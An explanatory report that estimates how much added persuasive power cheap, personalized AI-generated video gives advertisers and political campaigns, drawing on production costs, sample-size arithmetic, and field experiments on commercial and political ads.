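# How much persuasive power cheap, personalized AI-generated video adds

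## What is being measured, and what generated video changes

Generated video is video that an AI model makes wholly or mostly from a written description, or from photographs or recordings of a real person. Companies use it to sell things, and political campaigns and propagandists use it to persuade people. Campaigns in the United States had spent $137 million on AI-made ads by October 2026, up from almost nothing in the previous election cycle, as Rogelberg reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). One person can now make an ad that used to need a crew, with a different version for each group or even each viewer. Many people fear that this gives advertisers and propagandists new power over what the public believes, buys and votes for. How much persuasive power generated video adds depends on what it is compared with.

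### The added effect

Suppose a candidate for statewide office has a 30-second ad about the cost of living, shot with a camera crew. An adviser proposes replacing it with a thousand AI-generated versions, each addressed to one kind of voter, such as young renters in the capital or retired farmers. Two million voters will see an ad either way, so each generated version would reach about two thousand of them.

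Suppose also that 50.0% of these voters would back the candidate if they saw no ad, 50.5% after the ordinary ad, and 50.6% after the generated one. The generated ad raises support by 0.6 percentage points compared with no ad, but the ordinary ad would have raised it by 0.5, so switching adds only 0.1. This 0.1-point difference is the added effect, which is the effect of the new message minus the effect of the baseline message (the ordinary message it would replace).

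A generated ad can be persuasive but less so than the ad it replaces. If support had been 50.3% after the generated ads, it would still have been higher than with no ad, but the campaign would have lost 0.2 points by using them instead of the original ads. A study that compares generated ads only with no ad therefore cannot settle whether to switch. A study that compares the two ads directly can, and it does not need a group that sees no ad, because support without any ad cancels out when one ad's effect is subtracted from the other's.

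The right baseline depends on what the sender would have used instead. A town council candidate who could never have paid for a video would have sent a leaflet or nothing. If the alternative is nothing, the added effect is the video's whole effect. So the same technology may add little to a rich campaign and a good deal to a poor one.

### How generated video is made

A text-to-video model generates video from a written description of a scene. The most common design, diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the description, until coherent frames remain. Most current models also accept pictures as a guide. The financial company Chime made a national television ad by animating photographs of nearly 100 customers with software from the video company Runway, according to gen-ai.news' *How Chime Used Runway to Produce Their Latest National TV Spot* (2026).

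Until recently, the obvious limits on generated video were length and sound. By November 2026, built-in sound had become standard and the usual clip ran 15 to 30 seconds, the length of an ordinary commercial, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Models can now also edit existing clips. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* describes a model that alters part of a clip on request and leaves the rest as it was. With the newest version, as 杨 reported in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布* (2026), a user can swap the background or the product in a finished clip, and so make variants for different audiences without regenerating the whole clip.

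The other method starts with footage of a real speaker, which software uses to build a digital avatar, a reusable copy of the face and usually the voice. To make one of Google's avatars, people must record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. A speech model reads a new script in the copied voice, and a video model redraws the mouth and the face around it to match the sounds, which is what "lip-syncing" means here. The candidate in the example could record once and appear in a thousand ads. Similar tools can produce deepfakes, which are generated or altered videos, audio or images that show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

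General-purpose AI agents can now carry out every step of making a video. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026) describes a test in which a video maker gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction. The model did the research, wrote the script, generated narration in a cloned voice, added a digital presenter and edited the result into a video ready to post.

### What it costs to make and to show

Generating the video is the cheapest part. Google charges about $0.07 a second for video at 720p and $0.104 at the sharper 1080p, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, so 30 seconds cost about $2.10 or $3.12. Nangia (2026) announced these prices for Google in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* as a 30% cut, and the previous version cost $0.10 a second at 720p, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. In September 2025, Google lowered the price of Veo 3 with sound, then its leading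 model, from $0.75 to $0.40 a second, or from $22.50 to $12 for 30 seconds (The Decoder, 2025). Prices still vary widely between models. MAGI-2, a Chinese model, makes 30 seconds of 1080p video with sound in one go for 0.5 yuan a second, or about $2 in all, which is a tenth of what its competitor Seedance 2.5 costs, according to 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026).

A finished ad costs more than one successful generation because many attempts fail. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 hands-on comparison of four models, reports faces that change between shots and signs full of garbled characters, and counts failed attempts in the real price of a usable clip. The video software company invideo puts finished AI ads at about $30 for a simple product swap, $145 for a version with a new character and language, and $1,300 for a brand film. The marketing blog prst.media gives a median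 of $1,500 to $6,000 for professional work and an average saving of 42%. That saving is far smaller than headline cases suggest, including one the blog itself reports, in which the prediction market Kalshi got a 30-second spot for the 2025 NBA Finals in two days for $2,000, compared with more than $200,000 for a conventional ad.

Adwave, which sells an AI ad maker, estimates that traditional production costs $2,000 to $8,000 for a simple local video, $10,000 to $50,000 for a mid-range one, and $100,000 to $500,000 or more for a national commercial. Amazon Ads says a traditionally produced streaming TV ad costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months. Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell AI tools, and the low ones are best read as the cost when all goes well. But the cost gap between traditional and AI production is too wide for sellers' exaggeration to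 explain.

Showing the ad is a separate expense that AI generation does not reduce. Advertisers pay per thousand showings, at rates that vary with the platform, audience and season. At an assumed round rate of $20 per thousand, showing an ad five times to each of the two million voters takes ten million showings and costs $200,000. The table compares the cost of making a thousand versions with the number of extra showings of the existing ad that the same money would buy.

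| How the campaign makes each version | Cost per version | Cost of 1,000 versions | Extra showings for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at 1080p, first attempt usable | $3.12 | $3,120 | 156,000 (1.6% more) |
| Generation at 1080p, five attempts each | $15.60 | $15,600 | 780,000 (7.8% more) |
| Finished version at invideo's price for a new character and language | $145 | $145,000 | 7.25 million (72.5% more) |
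| Separate mid-range traditional shoot | $10,000 | $10 million | 500 million (5,000% more) |

The percentages are also the minimum improvement in persuasion per showing that would justify making the thousand versions, if every further showing works as well as the last. With a smaller improvement, the campaign would do better to buy more time for the ordinary ad. Repeated showings usually become less effective, which lowers the minimum somewhat, while a price of $10 per thousand showings would double it. Traditional production could never meet this minimum, but generation alone might meet it with a very small added effect.

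Making a separate video for each of two million voters would cost $6.24 million at $3.12 per video, about 31 times the cost of showing the videos. A campaign that wants a video for each voter has to reduce that cost, for instance by regenerating only the opening seconds of each video.

### Five possible sources of added power

Cheap generation could add persuasive power through the video format, fabricated events, personalization, the chance to pick the best of many versions, and the volume of video. Each of these has its own baseline, and evidence for one is not evidence for another, though people often group them all as "AI persuasion".

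Moving pictures and a human voice may hold attention better than print, or leave a stronger impression of having witnessed something. The baseline for this effect is the same claim in text or a still image. The candidate in the example gains nothing from it, because the ordinary ad is already a video. It matters for senders who could previously afford only text.

Fabrication means showing something that never happened, such as a rival taking a bribe. People could already tell such a lie in writing or by putting a false caption on an old clip. The persuasive power that generation adds is the difference in effect between a convincing fake and the same lie told in those ways.

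Personalization changes a message's content to fit what the sender knows about one person, whereas microtargeting chooses which ready-made message each narrow group receives. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. Let U(v | u, p, c) be the usefulness to the advertiser of showing video v to user u, for product p, in context c. Present systems pick the video with the highest U from a small pool of finished ads. *NextAds* proposes searching all possible videos and generating the best one when the viewer arrives. Because the pool is part of that larger set, the best possible video is at least as good as the best one in the pool. But a real system can only estimate U from data such as age and viewing history, and if the estimate is wrong, the system can generate a worse video than the ad it already had. Even a perfect search gains little if the pool already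 holds a good ad for nearly everyone.

A sender can also generate a thousand drafts and show everyone only the best one, without using personal data. The gain over choosing among three or four drafts depends on how much the drafts differ in persuasive effect and on whether the sender can tell which is best.

Volume is the hardest of the five to study. A propagandist who posts a hundred times as many videos as before may have a larger total effect even if no single video is more persuasive than the old ones. In that case, an experiment on single messages would show no added effect. But viewers have limited time, and where the sender pays for each showing, more videos do not mean more views.

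### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers and advertisers measure a message's success at different stages: views, clicks, attitudes (how warmly someone feels about a candidate or a product), intentions (what they say they will do), and finally the vote or the purchase. Success at one stage does not necessarily lead to success at the next.

Suppose 100,000 people see an ordinary ad for a pair of shoes, 1,000 click on it, and 60 buy. Another 100,000 see a generated ad with a talking shoe in it. This time 2,000 click, many out of curiosity, and again 60 buy. The generated ad doubled the clicks but added no purchases. In politics, the effect is often lost at a later stage, between attitude or intention and the vote. A voter whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will most likely still vote for the opponent. Others say they intend to vote but stay at home, or forget the ad by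 election day. Clicks can also understate an ad's effect, since people who never click may buy the shoes in a shop a week later.

This matters for any system that uses feedback to improve its ads. The signals that Xu and colleagues list for revising a video include viewing time, skips and purchases. A retailer can use purchases, but a political campaign cannot observe how anyone voted because the ballot is secret. It has to tune its videos using less direct measures such as viewing time, and the most watched version may not be the most persuasive.

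### How experiments measure the difference

People who saw an ad may differ from those who did not in other ways, such as how much time they spend online. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the ad. Suppose 10,000 people get an ad and 10,000 get none, and 5,060 of the first group and 5,000 of the second then vote for the candidate. The average treatment effect is the difference between 50.6% and 50.0%, or 0.6 percentage points. Because this is an average, the ad could have won over 300 people and put off 240.

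In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, show them a message and question them immediately afterwards. These studies can compare two ads cleanly, but nearly everyone watches, and the outcomes are attitudes and intentions. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life, where most may scroll past it. If an ad moves those who watch it by 0.4 points, but only a quarter of the people assigned to it watch, the field experiment measures an average effect of 0.1 points. Ad platforms' software may also show two competing ads to different kinds of people, a problem called divergent delivery. If one ad went mostly to the young and the other to the old, age alone could explain the difference in clicks.

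Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. If the share of viewers who buy a product rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, that is an increase of 0.2 percentage points, or 20%, and an advertising firm is more likely to quote the 20%. For attitudes, researchers often use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If ratings of a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, an ad that raises the average by one point has an effect of 0.04 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, as is usual, an effect of that size would move a person from the exact middle of the ranking to above about 51.6% of the others. SDs can't be converted into votes at a fixed rate, because the number of votes changed depends on how many people are close to switching sides.

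Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At that power, with support near 50% and the standard 5% risk of a false positive, a simple comparison needs about 109,000 people in each group to detect the 0.6 points that the generated ads gain over no ads. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting the added effect of 0.1 points takes 36 times as many people, or about 3.9 million in each group, which is nearly twice the candidate's whole audience of two million.

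## Field experiments on commercial advertising: small effects that are hard to detect

Few political campaigns could run an experiment with 3.9 million people in each group, but large companies can, because platforms such as Facebook and Google will randomize millions of users for them and record who later visits the company's website or buys something. These experiments are the best evidence on what an ordinary ad achieves when people come across it in daily life. Nearly all of them compare an ad with no ad, so they measure the whole effect of the baseline message, not how much a better message would add. They do show that the baseline effect is small.

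### What an ordinary online ad achieves

Each time a user opens a page, the platform auctions the ad space. The auction favors ads that the user seems likely to act on, so people who see an ad differ from people who don't. Facebook's experiments avoid this bias by randomly splitting the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. The ad competes in the auctions for both groups, but when it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen if the advertiser had not run the ad.

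Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analyzed 663 of these experiments, chosen to represent the large ones that advertisers run in the United States. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million users, and 77% of its test group saw the ad at least once. They report lift, the percentage increase over what the people who saw the ad would have done without it. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a product page, 18% for middle steps such as putting a product in the online cart, and 5% for final steps, mostly purchases and registrations.

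The median effect on purchases or sign-ups was 0.02 percentage points, or 20 extra for every 100,000 people who saw the ad. A generated ad that worked 20% better would bring in 24, which is four more per 100,000.

Google's experiments gave similar results. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, studied 432 experiments with display ads, the banners and videos that appear on other companies' websites. The average experiment reached over 4 million users. The median lift was 17% for visits to the advertiser's site and 8% for conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted). The middle 90% of conversion results ranged from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 83.4%. That range reflects both noise and real differences between products, audiences and ads.

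The typical ad may well have a smaller effect than these medians. Both samples consist of companies that chose to run experiments, generally with large budgets. Gordon and colleagues also kept only outcomes with at least 5,000 conversions in the test group, and among campaigns of equal size, those that worked were more likely to meet that threshold.

Ads raise purchases by a smaller percentage than they raise visits. Johnson and colleagues found that a 10% lift in visits went with a lift of only 5.1% in conversions at the median, because the extra visitors an ad attracts are less likely to buy than the people who would have come anyway. Studies that judge generated ads by clicks may therefore overstate the effect on sales, although Johnson and colleagues compared ads with no ads, and the ratio could differ between two ads.

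They also found no large delayed effect that short experiments would miss. In the four weeks after the average campaign ended, the lift in the number of visitors grew by 6%, and for the median campaign it did not grow. In about a third of campaigns, the cumulative lift in visits fell after the campaign ended, which suggests that some ads only bring forward visits that people would have made later.

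### Search ads and television ads

The added effect of an ad can be close to zero even when many people click on it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large field experiments at eBay on the ads that search engines place among their results. Ads on searches for the company's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach the site, and without the ad can get there through the free link further down the page, which is the baseline message here. Across all of eBay's paid search ads, the returns were a fraction of earlier non-randomized estimates.

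Television is closer to the subject, since its ads are professionally made videos. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated, without a randomized experiment, how TV advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Companies buy as much as 80% of their TV advertising well in advance, and what they can add later depends on which slots local stations have left. So a brand may advertise more in one city than in another, or a week earlier, for reasons unrelated to demand. The authors compared sales across these accidental differences, adjusting for the store, the season and national trends. The estimates would be biased if companies aimed their ads at sudden local surges in demand, so as a check the authors also compared neighboring counties on either side of TV market boundaries.

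The median advertising elasticity, the percentage change in present and future sales from a 1% increase in advertising, was 0.014. At that elasticity, doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollars spent on advertising in a given week lost money. The whole advertising schedule paid for itself for only about a third of brands.

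An elasticity measures the effect of showing the same ads more often, and a better ad might have a larger effect without being shown more. If extra showings help the candidate as little as they help most of these brands, the thousand generated versions can cover their cost with a smaller improvement than the one in the earlier cost comparison.

### How far non-randomized estimates miss

Many advertisers skip the control group and compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't, adjusting for the differences they know about. Gordon and colleagues tested this approach by estimating ads' effects with two such methods, without using the control groups, and comparing the estimates with the experimental results. The first method matches people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The second, double machine learning, also predicts how likely each person is to buy. The data included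 over 5,000 facts about each user, more than almost any advertiser has.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An earlier paper by Gordon and other co-authors (2019) tested matching and similar methods on 15 Facebook experiments. Those were large too, with 2 million to 150 million users each, according to a presentation by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016).

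The errors are large because the effect is small compared with the differences between people. Suppose an ad costs half a cent per viewer and each extra sale brings $30 in profit. The ad breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If the platform's targeting picks viewers who were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that difference is 60 times the effect the ad needs to break even. So when a seller of video tools reports that people who watched a generated ad bought more than people who didn't, the comparison is very little evidence of the ad's effect.

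### A profitable campaign that barely shows in the data

Randomization removes this bias but not the noise in sales. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the ads. The retailers' data covered purchases both in shops and online. People rarely buy from any one retailer, and the amounts they spend vary widely, so the standard deviation of sales per person is commonly ten times the average.

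The working version of *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) works through a typical two-week retail campaign. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of every dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a return of 25%, the campaign must bring in $0.175 of gross profit per person, which takes $0.35 of extra sales. The average person spends $7 at the retailer in those two weeks, so sales must rise by 5%. The standard deviation of spending per person is $75.

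R² is the share of all the variation in sales that the campaign explains. With two groups of equal size, each group's average lies half the effect away from the overall average, so R² is a quarter of the squared ratio of the effect to the standard deviation:

R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² = 0.0000054

A campaign that earns a 25% return in two weeks explains about five millionths of the variation in what people spend. An experiment with a million people in each group would usually detect the effect, but one with 100,000 in each would miss it about three times in four.

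It is also harder to show that an ad was profitable than to show that it had any effect. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment, the range of returns compatible with the data, was over 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the 25 experiments had enough statistical power to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao caution that these results may not apply to small firms or new products, where an ad can have a proportionally larger effect.

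### How many people an experiment needs

A simple formula gives the number of people that each of two equal groups must contain:

n per group = 15.7 × variance / effect²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The number 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual two-sided 5% test, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of experiments to pass. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in both groups.

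For a yes-or-no outcome such as supporting a candidate, the variance is the share who say yes times the share who say no, or 0.25 when support is near 50%. Suppose an ordinary ad raises support by 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that effect takes 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.007², or about 80,000 people per group. If a generated ad is 20% more persuasive, it raises support by another 0.14 points. That difference is a fifth of the ordinary ad's effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, about 2 million per group.

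Data on each person from before the experiment can substantially reduce the required sample sizes. If researchers ask people whom they support before showing the ad and again afterwards, only the part of the second answer that the first doesn't predict counts as noise. When the correlation between the two answers is r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 19% of the original, so 80,000 people becomes about 15,000.

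| Outcome | People per group to detect the ordinary ad | People per group to detect an ad that works 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| Support near 50%, ordinary ad adds 0.7 points | 80,000 | 2.0 million |
| The same, with an earlier answer from each person (correlation 0.9) | 15,000 | 380,000 |
| Sales in Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign | 720,000 | 18 million |
| Median final step in the experiments of Gordon and colleagues (0.0036 SD) | 1.2 million | 30 million |

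Purchases are harder to predict than political opinions, because someone who bought a coat last month may buy nothing this month. Lewis and Rao used customers' past purchases where available, along with demographic data and online behavior, and their intervals were still as wide as described above. In elections, researchers can measure support before and after only by surveying people, and some who answer the first survey won't answer the second.

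### Why small studies that find something exaggerate it

A study that is too small usually finds no statistically significant effect, and when it does find one, the estimate is too large. Suppose researchers test the ad that adds 0.7 percentage points, with 5,000 people in each group. The standard error is then one percentage point, so the estimate must be at least 1.96 points to be statistically significant. A correct estimate of 0.7 would not be significant, and one that reached significance by chance would be at least 2.8 times the true effect.

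About 11% of such studies would reach significance, and those that did would estimate an effect of 2.4 points on average, 3.5 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin, whom Lewis and Rao cite on this point, call that ratio the exaggeration factor. The problem is far worse for added effects. If studies used the same 10,000 people to compare the ordinary ad with one that works 20% better, about 5% would reach significance, barely more than if the two ads worked equally well. The significant estimates would be about 17 times too large on average, and about a third of them would favor the wrong ad.

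If researchers mostly publish significant results, or companies mostly advertise them, a whole literature can overstate the effects of ads. Shapiro and colleagues found a median elasticity of 0.014 and a mean of 0.023, while earlier surveys of published estimates reported an average above 0.15. They name selective publication as one possible reason for the gap, along with older analyses that failed to separate the effect of ads from other causes of sales. Experiments on 141 brands in the 1980s support this reading. Cable systems sent different ads to randomly chosen households, and the results were almost certainly not selected for being significant. The average elasticity for established products was 0.05, about a third of the published average. So when a small study reports that a new kind of ad doubled sales, the study's small size is a reason to expect a much smaller true effect.

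### Divergent delivery

Ad platforms' own A/B tests can give misleading comparisons between a generated ad and an ordinary one. An A/B test randomly divides an audience in two and makes one half eligible to see ad A and the other half eligible to see ad B. The platform's software then shows each ad only to the eligible people who seem most likely to respond to it, so the people who see A can differ from the people who see B.

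Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote beautiful gardens or gardens that save water. The ad platform may show the water-saving ad mostly to nature lovers and the beauty ad mostly to people interested in crafts and decoration. If the water-saving ad then gets more inquiries, the landscaper can't tell whether the ad was better or whether nature lovers would have responded more to any ad from this business.

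The comparison can even rank the worse ad higher. Suppose that among keen gardeners 4.0% respond to ad A and 4.4% to ad B, and among everyone else 1.0% respond to A and 1.1% to B. Ad B's response rate is 10% higher in both groups. But if keen gardeners make up 60% of those who see A and 40% of those who see B, the landscaper's report will show a response rate of 2.8% for A and 2.4% for B.

Braun and Schwartz documented the problem in a test of job ads they ran on Facebook with the City of Detroit. All the ads had the same audience, people aged 18 to 40 living near the city, and the test reached 96,150 of them. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a job in the domestic violence unit, which showed mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. For two public service ads, the shares were 57.0% and 50.8%. These gaps are modest,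 but gender was one of the few characteristics the researchers could check, and the software uses many others that advertisers never see.

Giving each ad its own control group does not solve the problem. It correctly measures each ad's lift among the people who saw that ad, but subtracting one lift from the other still compares two different audiences.

The largest study of the problem, by Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), comes mainly from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* covers 3,204 experiments that compared an ad with no ad and 181,890 A/B tests. It compares the groups on demographics, activity, and the 72 numbers with which Meta's ad system summarizes each user. Only 0.16% of the differences between groups were larger than 0.2 SD, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, in the experiments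 with a no-ad group, compared with 22% in the A/B tests. Imbalance between groups is therefore a problem for ordinary A/B tests but not for the experiments behind the lift figures above.

Burtch and colleagues also looked for a way to make A/B tests fairer. The imbalance shrank when both ads had identical goals, target audiences, budgets, bids and placements, and under the strictest settings they could no longer detect any. But only three of the 181,890 tests met those conditions. They found 17 more in two years of records and ran one of their own, with the same result. Braun and Schwartz argue that balance on visible characteristics doesn't prove balance on those the software uses. The 72 numbers partly address this concern, since they contain most of what Meta knows about a user that matters for ads. But 21 tests is still a small sample, and Burtch and colleagues themselves say that their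 settings don't guarantee a clean comparison.

Divergent delivery is not much of a problem for an advertiser who will keep using the same platform. That advertiser wants to know which ad does better when the platform chooses who sees it, and an A/B test comes close to measuring this. But testing whether generated video is more persuasive requires showing both ads to the same kinds of people. Divergent delivery is especially likely to mislead when the videos are tailored. A version that features a young renter may reach more young renters, and its higher response may come from them rather than from the tailoring. The same objection is part of the dispute over ads matched to viewers' personalities.

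### An effect that nobody detects may still exist

Many advertising experiments do not show a significant effect on the outcome the advertiser cares about most. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues analyzed, about 40% of the lifts in final steps were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 184 Google experiments with data on conversions, 53 showed a significant increase and 131 did not. If none of the 184 ads had worked, chance alone would have produced about five significant increases. Many of the other 131 campaigns must also have had some effect, because the experiments were too small to detect every real one.

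The pattern is similar but weaker for attitudes. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) covers 819 randomized experiments in which 174 organizations tested COVID-19 ads on Facebook and Instagram and then surveyed users. Seventy experiments showed an effect at the 5% level, compared with about 41 expected by chance. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 10%, 27 remained. This is fairly strong evidence that some of the ads changed survey answers, but much weaker evidence about which ones did.

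For a single campaign, the width of the confidence interval matters more than whether the result is significant. If a campaign has an estimated return of 10% and a standard error of 26 points (the median in Lewis and Rao's experiments), the 95% interval runs from a 41% loss to a 61% gain. The advertiser can't rule out that the ads lost money, or that they were among the company's best investments that year. The result would show that the ads were useless only if the whole interval fell below the smallest gain that would make them worth buying.

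That smallest gain can be far too small to detect. At five attempts per version, the candidate's thousand generated ads pay for themselves if they are 7.8% more persuasive per showing than the ordinary ad. If the ordinary ad adds 0.7 points, 7.8% of that is 0.055 points. Detecting it would take about 13 million people per group, but the candidate has only two million voters to reach in the state. The candidate could therefore gain or lose by switching and never know which. Combining many campaigns, as Johnson and colleagues did, can show whether generated ads work better on average, but not whether this candidate's ads do.

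Experiments of this size seldom miss large effects. For between 85% and 90% of the outcomes in the Facebook experiments, the chance of detecting a 20% lift was at least 50%. If a generated ad doubled the effect of the candidate's ordinary ad, a fair comparison with 80,000 people in each group would probably show it.

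## Experiments on political advertising: what ordinary campaign messages achieve

Because the ballot is secret, researchers who study political ads can't see how each person voted. Some ask people how they voted or intend to vote. Others use official records, but in the United States these list who voted and not for whom, so they can't be used to measure persuasion. Still others show ads in some towns and not others and compare the published results, but a few hundred towns give a much less precise estimate than millions of people would.

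In American general elections, these studies mostly find that an ordinary message changes the vote choice of fewer than one person in a hundred. The effects are often larger in referendums and races for lower offices.

### Messages in American general elections

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 2016 presidential campaign ads during the race. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The resulting 59 experiments covered 49 ads and 34,000 people. On average, a campaign ad moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points in the direction its sponsor wanted, with a standard error of 0.7, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.1. It also moved ratings of the candidate by a statistically significant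 but tiny 0.049 points on a five-point scale.

The 0.7-point effect matches the figure used for an ordinary ad in the sample-size examples above. The survey setting tends to produce a larger effect, but the participants were living through a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands of ads, and the experiments measured the effect of one more. If each further ad adds nearly as much as the last, a whole campaign could achieve much more than 0.7 points.

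Field experiments have found a smaller effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones. The earlier experiments covered mail, phone calls, home visits, television and online ads. Messages that arrived in the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points among the people they reached, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is therefore that a campaign wins one vote for every 800 people it contacts, and the most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

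This average weights more precise studies more heavily, and a single 2004 study of mailed leaflets accounts for about 72% of it. Without that study, the other 28 estimates average 0.44 points (interval −0.35 to 1.23). The earlier experiments are therefore weaker evidence against a half-point effect than the overall average suggests. Only four of the 29 estimates concern television or online ads, and Kalla and Broockman say they are less sure about those.

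Their own nine experiments make the near-zero result more convincing. In 2015 and 2016 they worked with a canvassing organization, Working America, whose staff asked voters at the door which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. Canvassers talked with voters in the comparison group about another subject. A doorstep conversation is harder to ignore than an ad, and research on turnout suggests that personal contact works better than other methods. Yet the average effect on vote choice was again zero.

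Social media ads did no better in Florida in 2018. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized Facebook and Instagram ads that users saw 1.1 million times and found a very small effect on the Democratic vote share.

### Whole campaigns, and ads that cancel out

Single messages may be too small a dose. One pollster compared testing them to giving half the subjects a potato chip and then checking everyone's health. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023), Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. The ads were a mix of videos and promoted news stories. Acronym withheld the ads from a random group of voters, and the researchers compared turnout among 287,735 people in that group with turnout among 1.7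 million people whom Acronym had targeted.

The average person reached saw Acronym's ads 754 times, at a cost of $4.46. The campaign changed turnout by −0.06 points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Facebook could match only about 60% of the targeted voters to accounts, so the effect on those who saw the ads may have been up to two thirds larger, but still tiny. The ads were meant mainly to change minds, which turnout does not measure. The comparison group also saw political ads from other advertisers, as Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of Facebook spending on federal races in the period, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

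In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 election and replaced them with other ads. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 132 political ads. Removing the ads had no significant effect on any of nine main outcomes, including political knowledge, polarization, turnout and vote choice. Any effect on how favorably people viewed Trump was smaller than 0.024 standard deviations.

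Removing both sides' ads at once can hide real effects, because opposing campaigns may cancel each other out. If Democratic ads win over 100 voters and Republican ads win over another 100, the totals are the same as with no ads. Allcott and colleagues could partly separate the two campaigns because each party had aimed its ads mostly at its own supporters. Across both groups of supporters, seeing the ads gained the user's own party an estimated 2.0 net votes per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Net votes are one candidate's votes minus the other's, so a voter who switches sides counts twice, and the estimate is equivalent to one switch per 100 users.

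That result just misses statistical significance. If it is correct, the ads cost about $70 per net vote, which would be cheap. Only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade, while 46% asked for donations.

Kalla and Broockman's experiments measure the effect of one side's message. An opponent doesn't know which voters are in the comparison group, so both groups face the same rival campaign. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out therefore can't explain the near-zero average effect. An election result, however, depends on the difference between the effects of the two sides' ads. If both candidates switch to AI-generated ads that are equally more persuasive, neither gains on the other, but a candidate who refused to switch would lose ground.

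### Elections in which ads did more

In September 2020, Italians voted on whether to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600. The populist parties behind the cut were sure to win, and hardly anyone campaigned. In *The Populist Dynamic*, Galasso, Morelli and colleagues (2024) showed 30-second video ads for a "No" vote in 200 small towns during the last two weeks before the vote. In 100 towns, the video argued that the cut would save each Italian only the price of one coffee a year and would weaken small regions. In the other 100, it attacked the politicians who had proposed the cut. The ads ran before other online videos, and viewers couldn't skip them.

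Compared with towns that got no ads, the attack video reduced the share of eligible voters who voted "Yes" by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Nearly all of the lost "Yes" voters stayed at home, since abstention rose by 1.8 points and the "No" vote did not grow. The video about the coffee reduced the "Yes" vote by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two ads, which measures the added effect of one over the other, was 0.9 points and also not significant.

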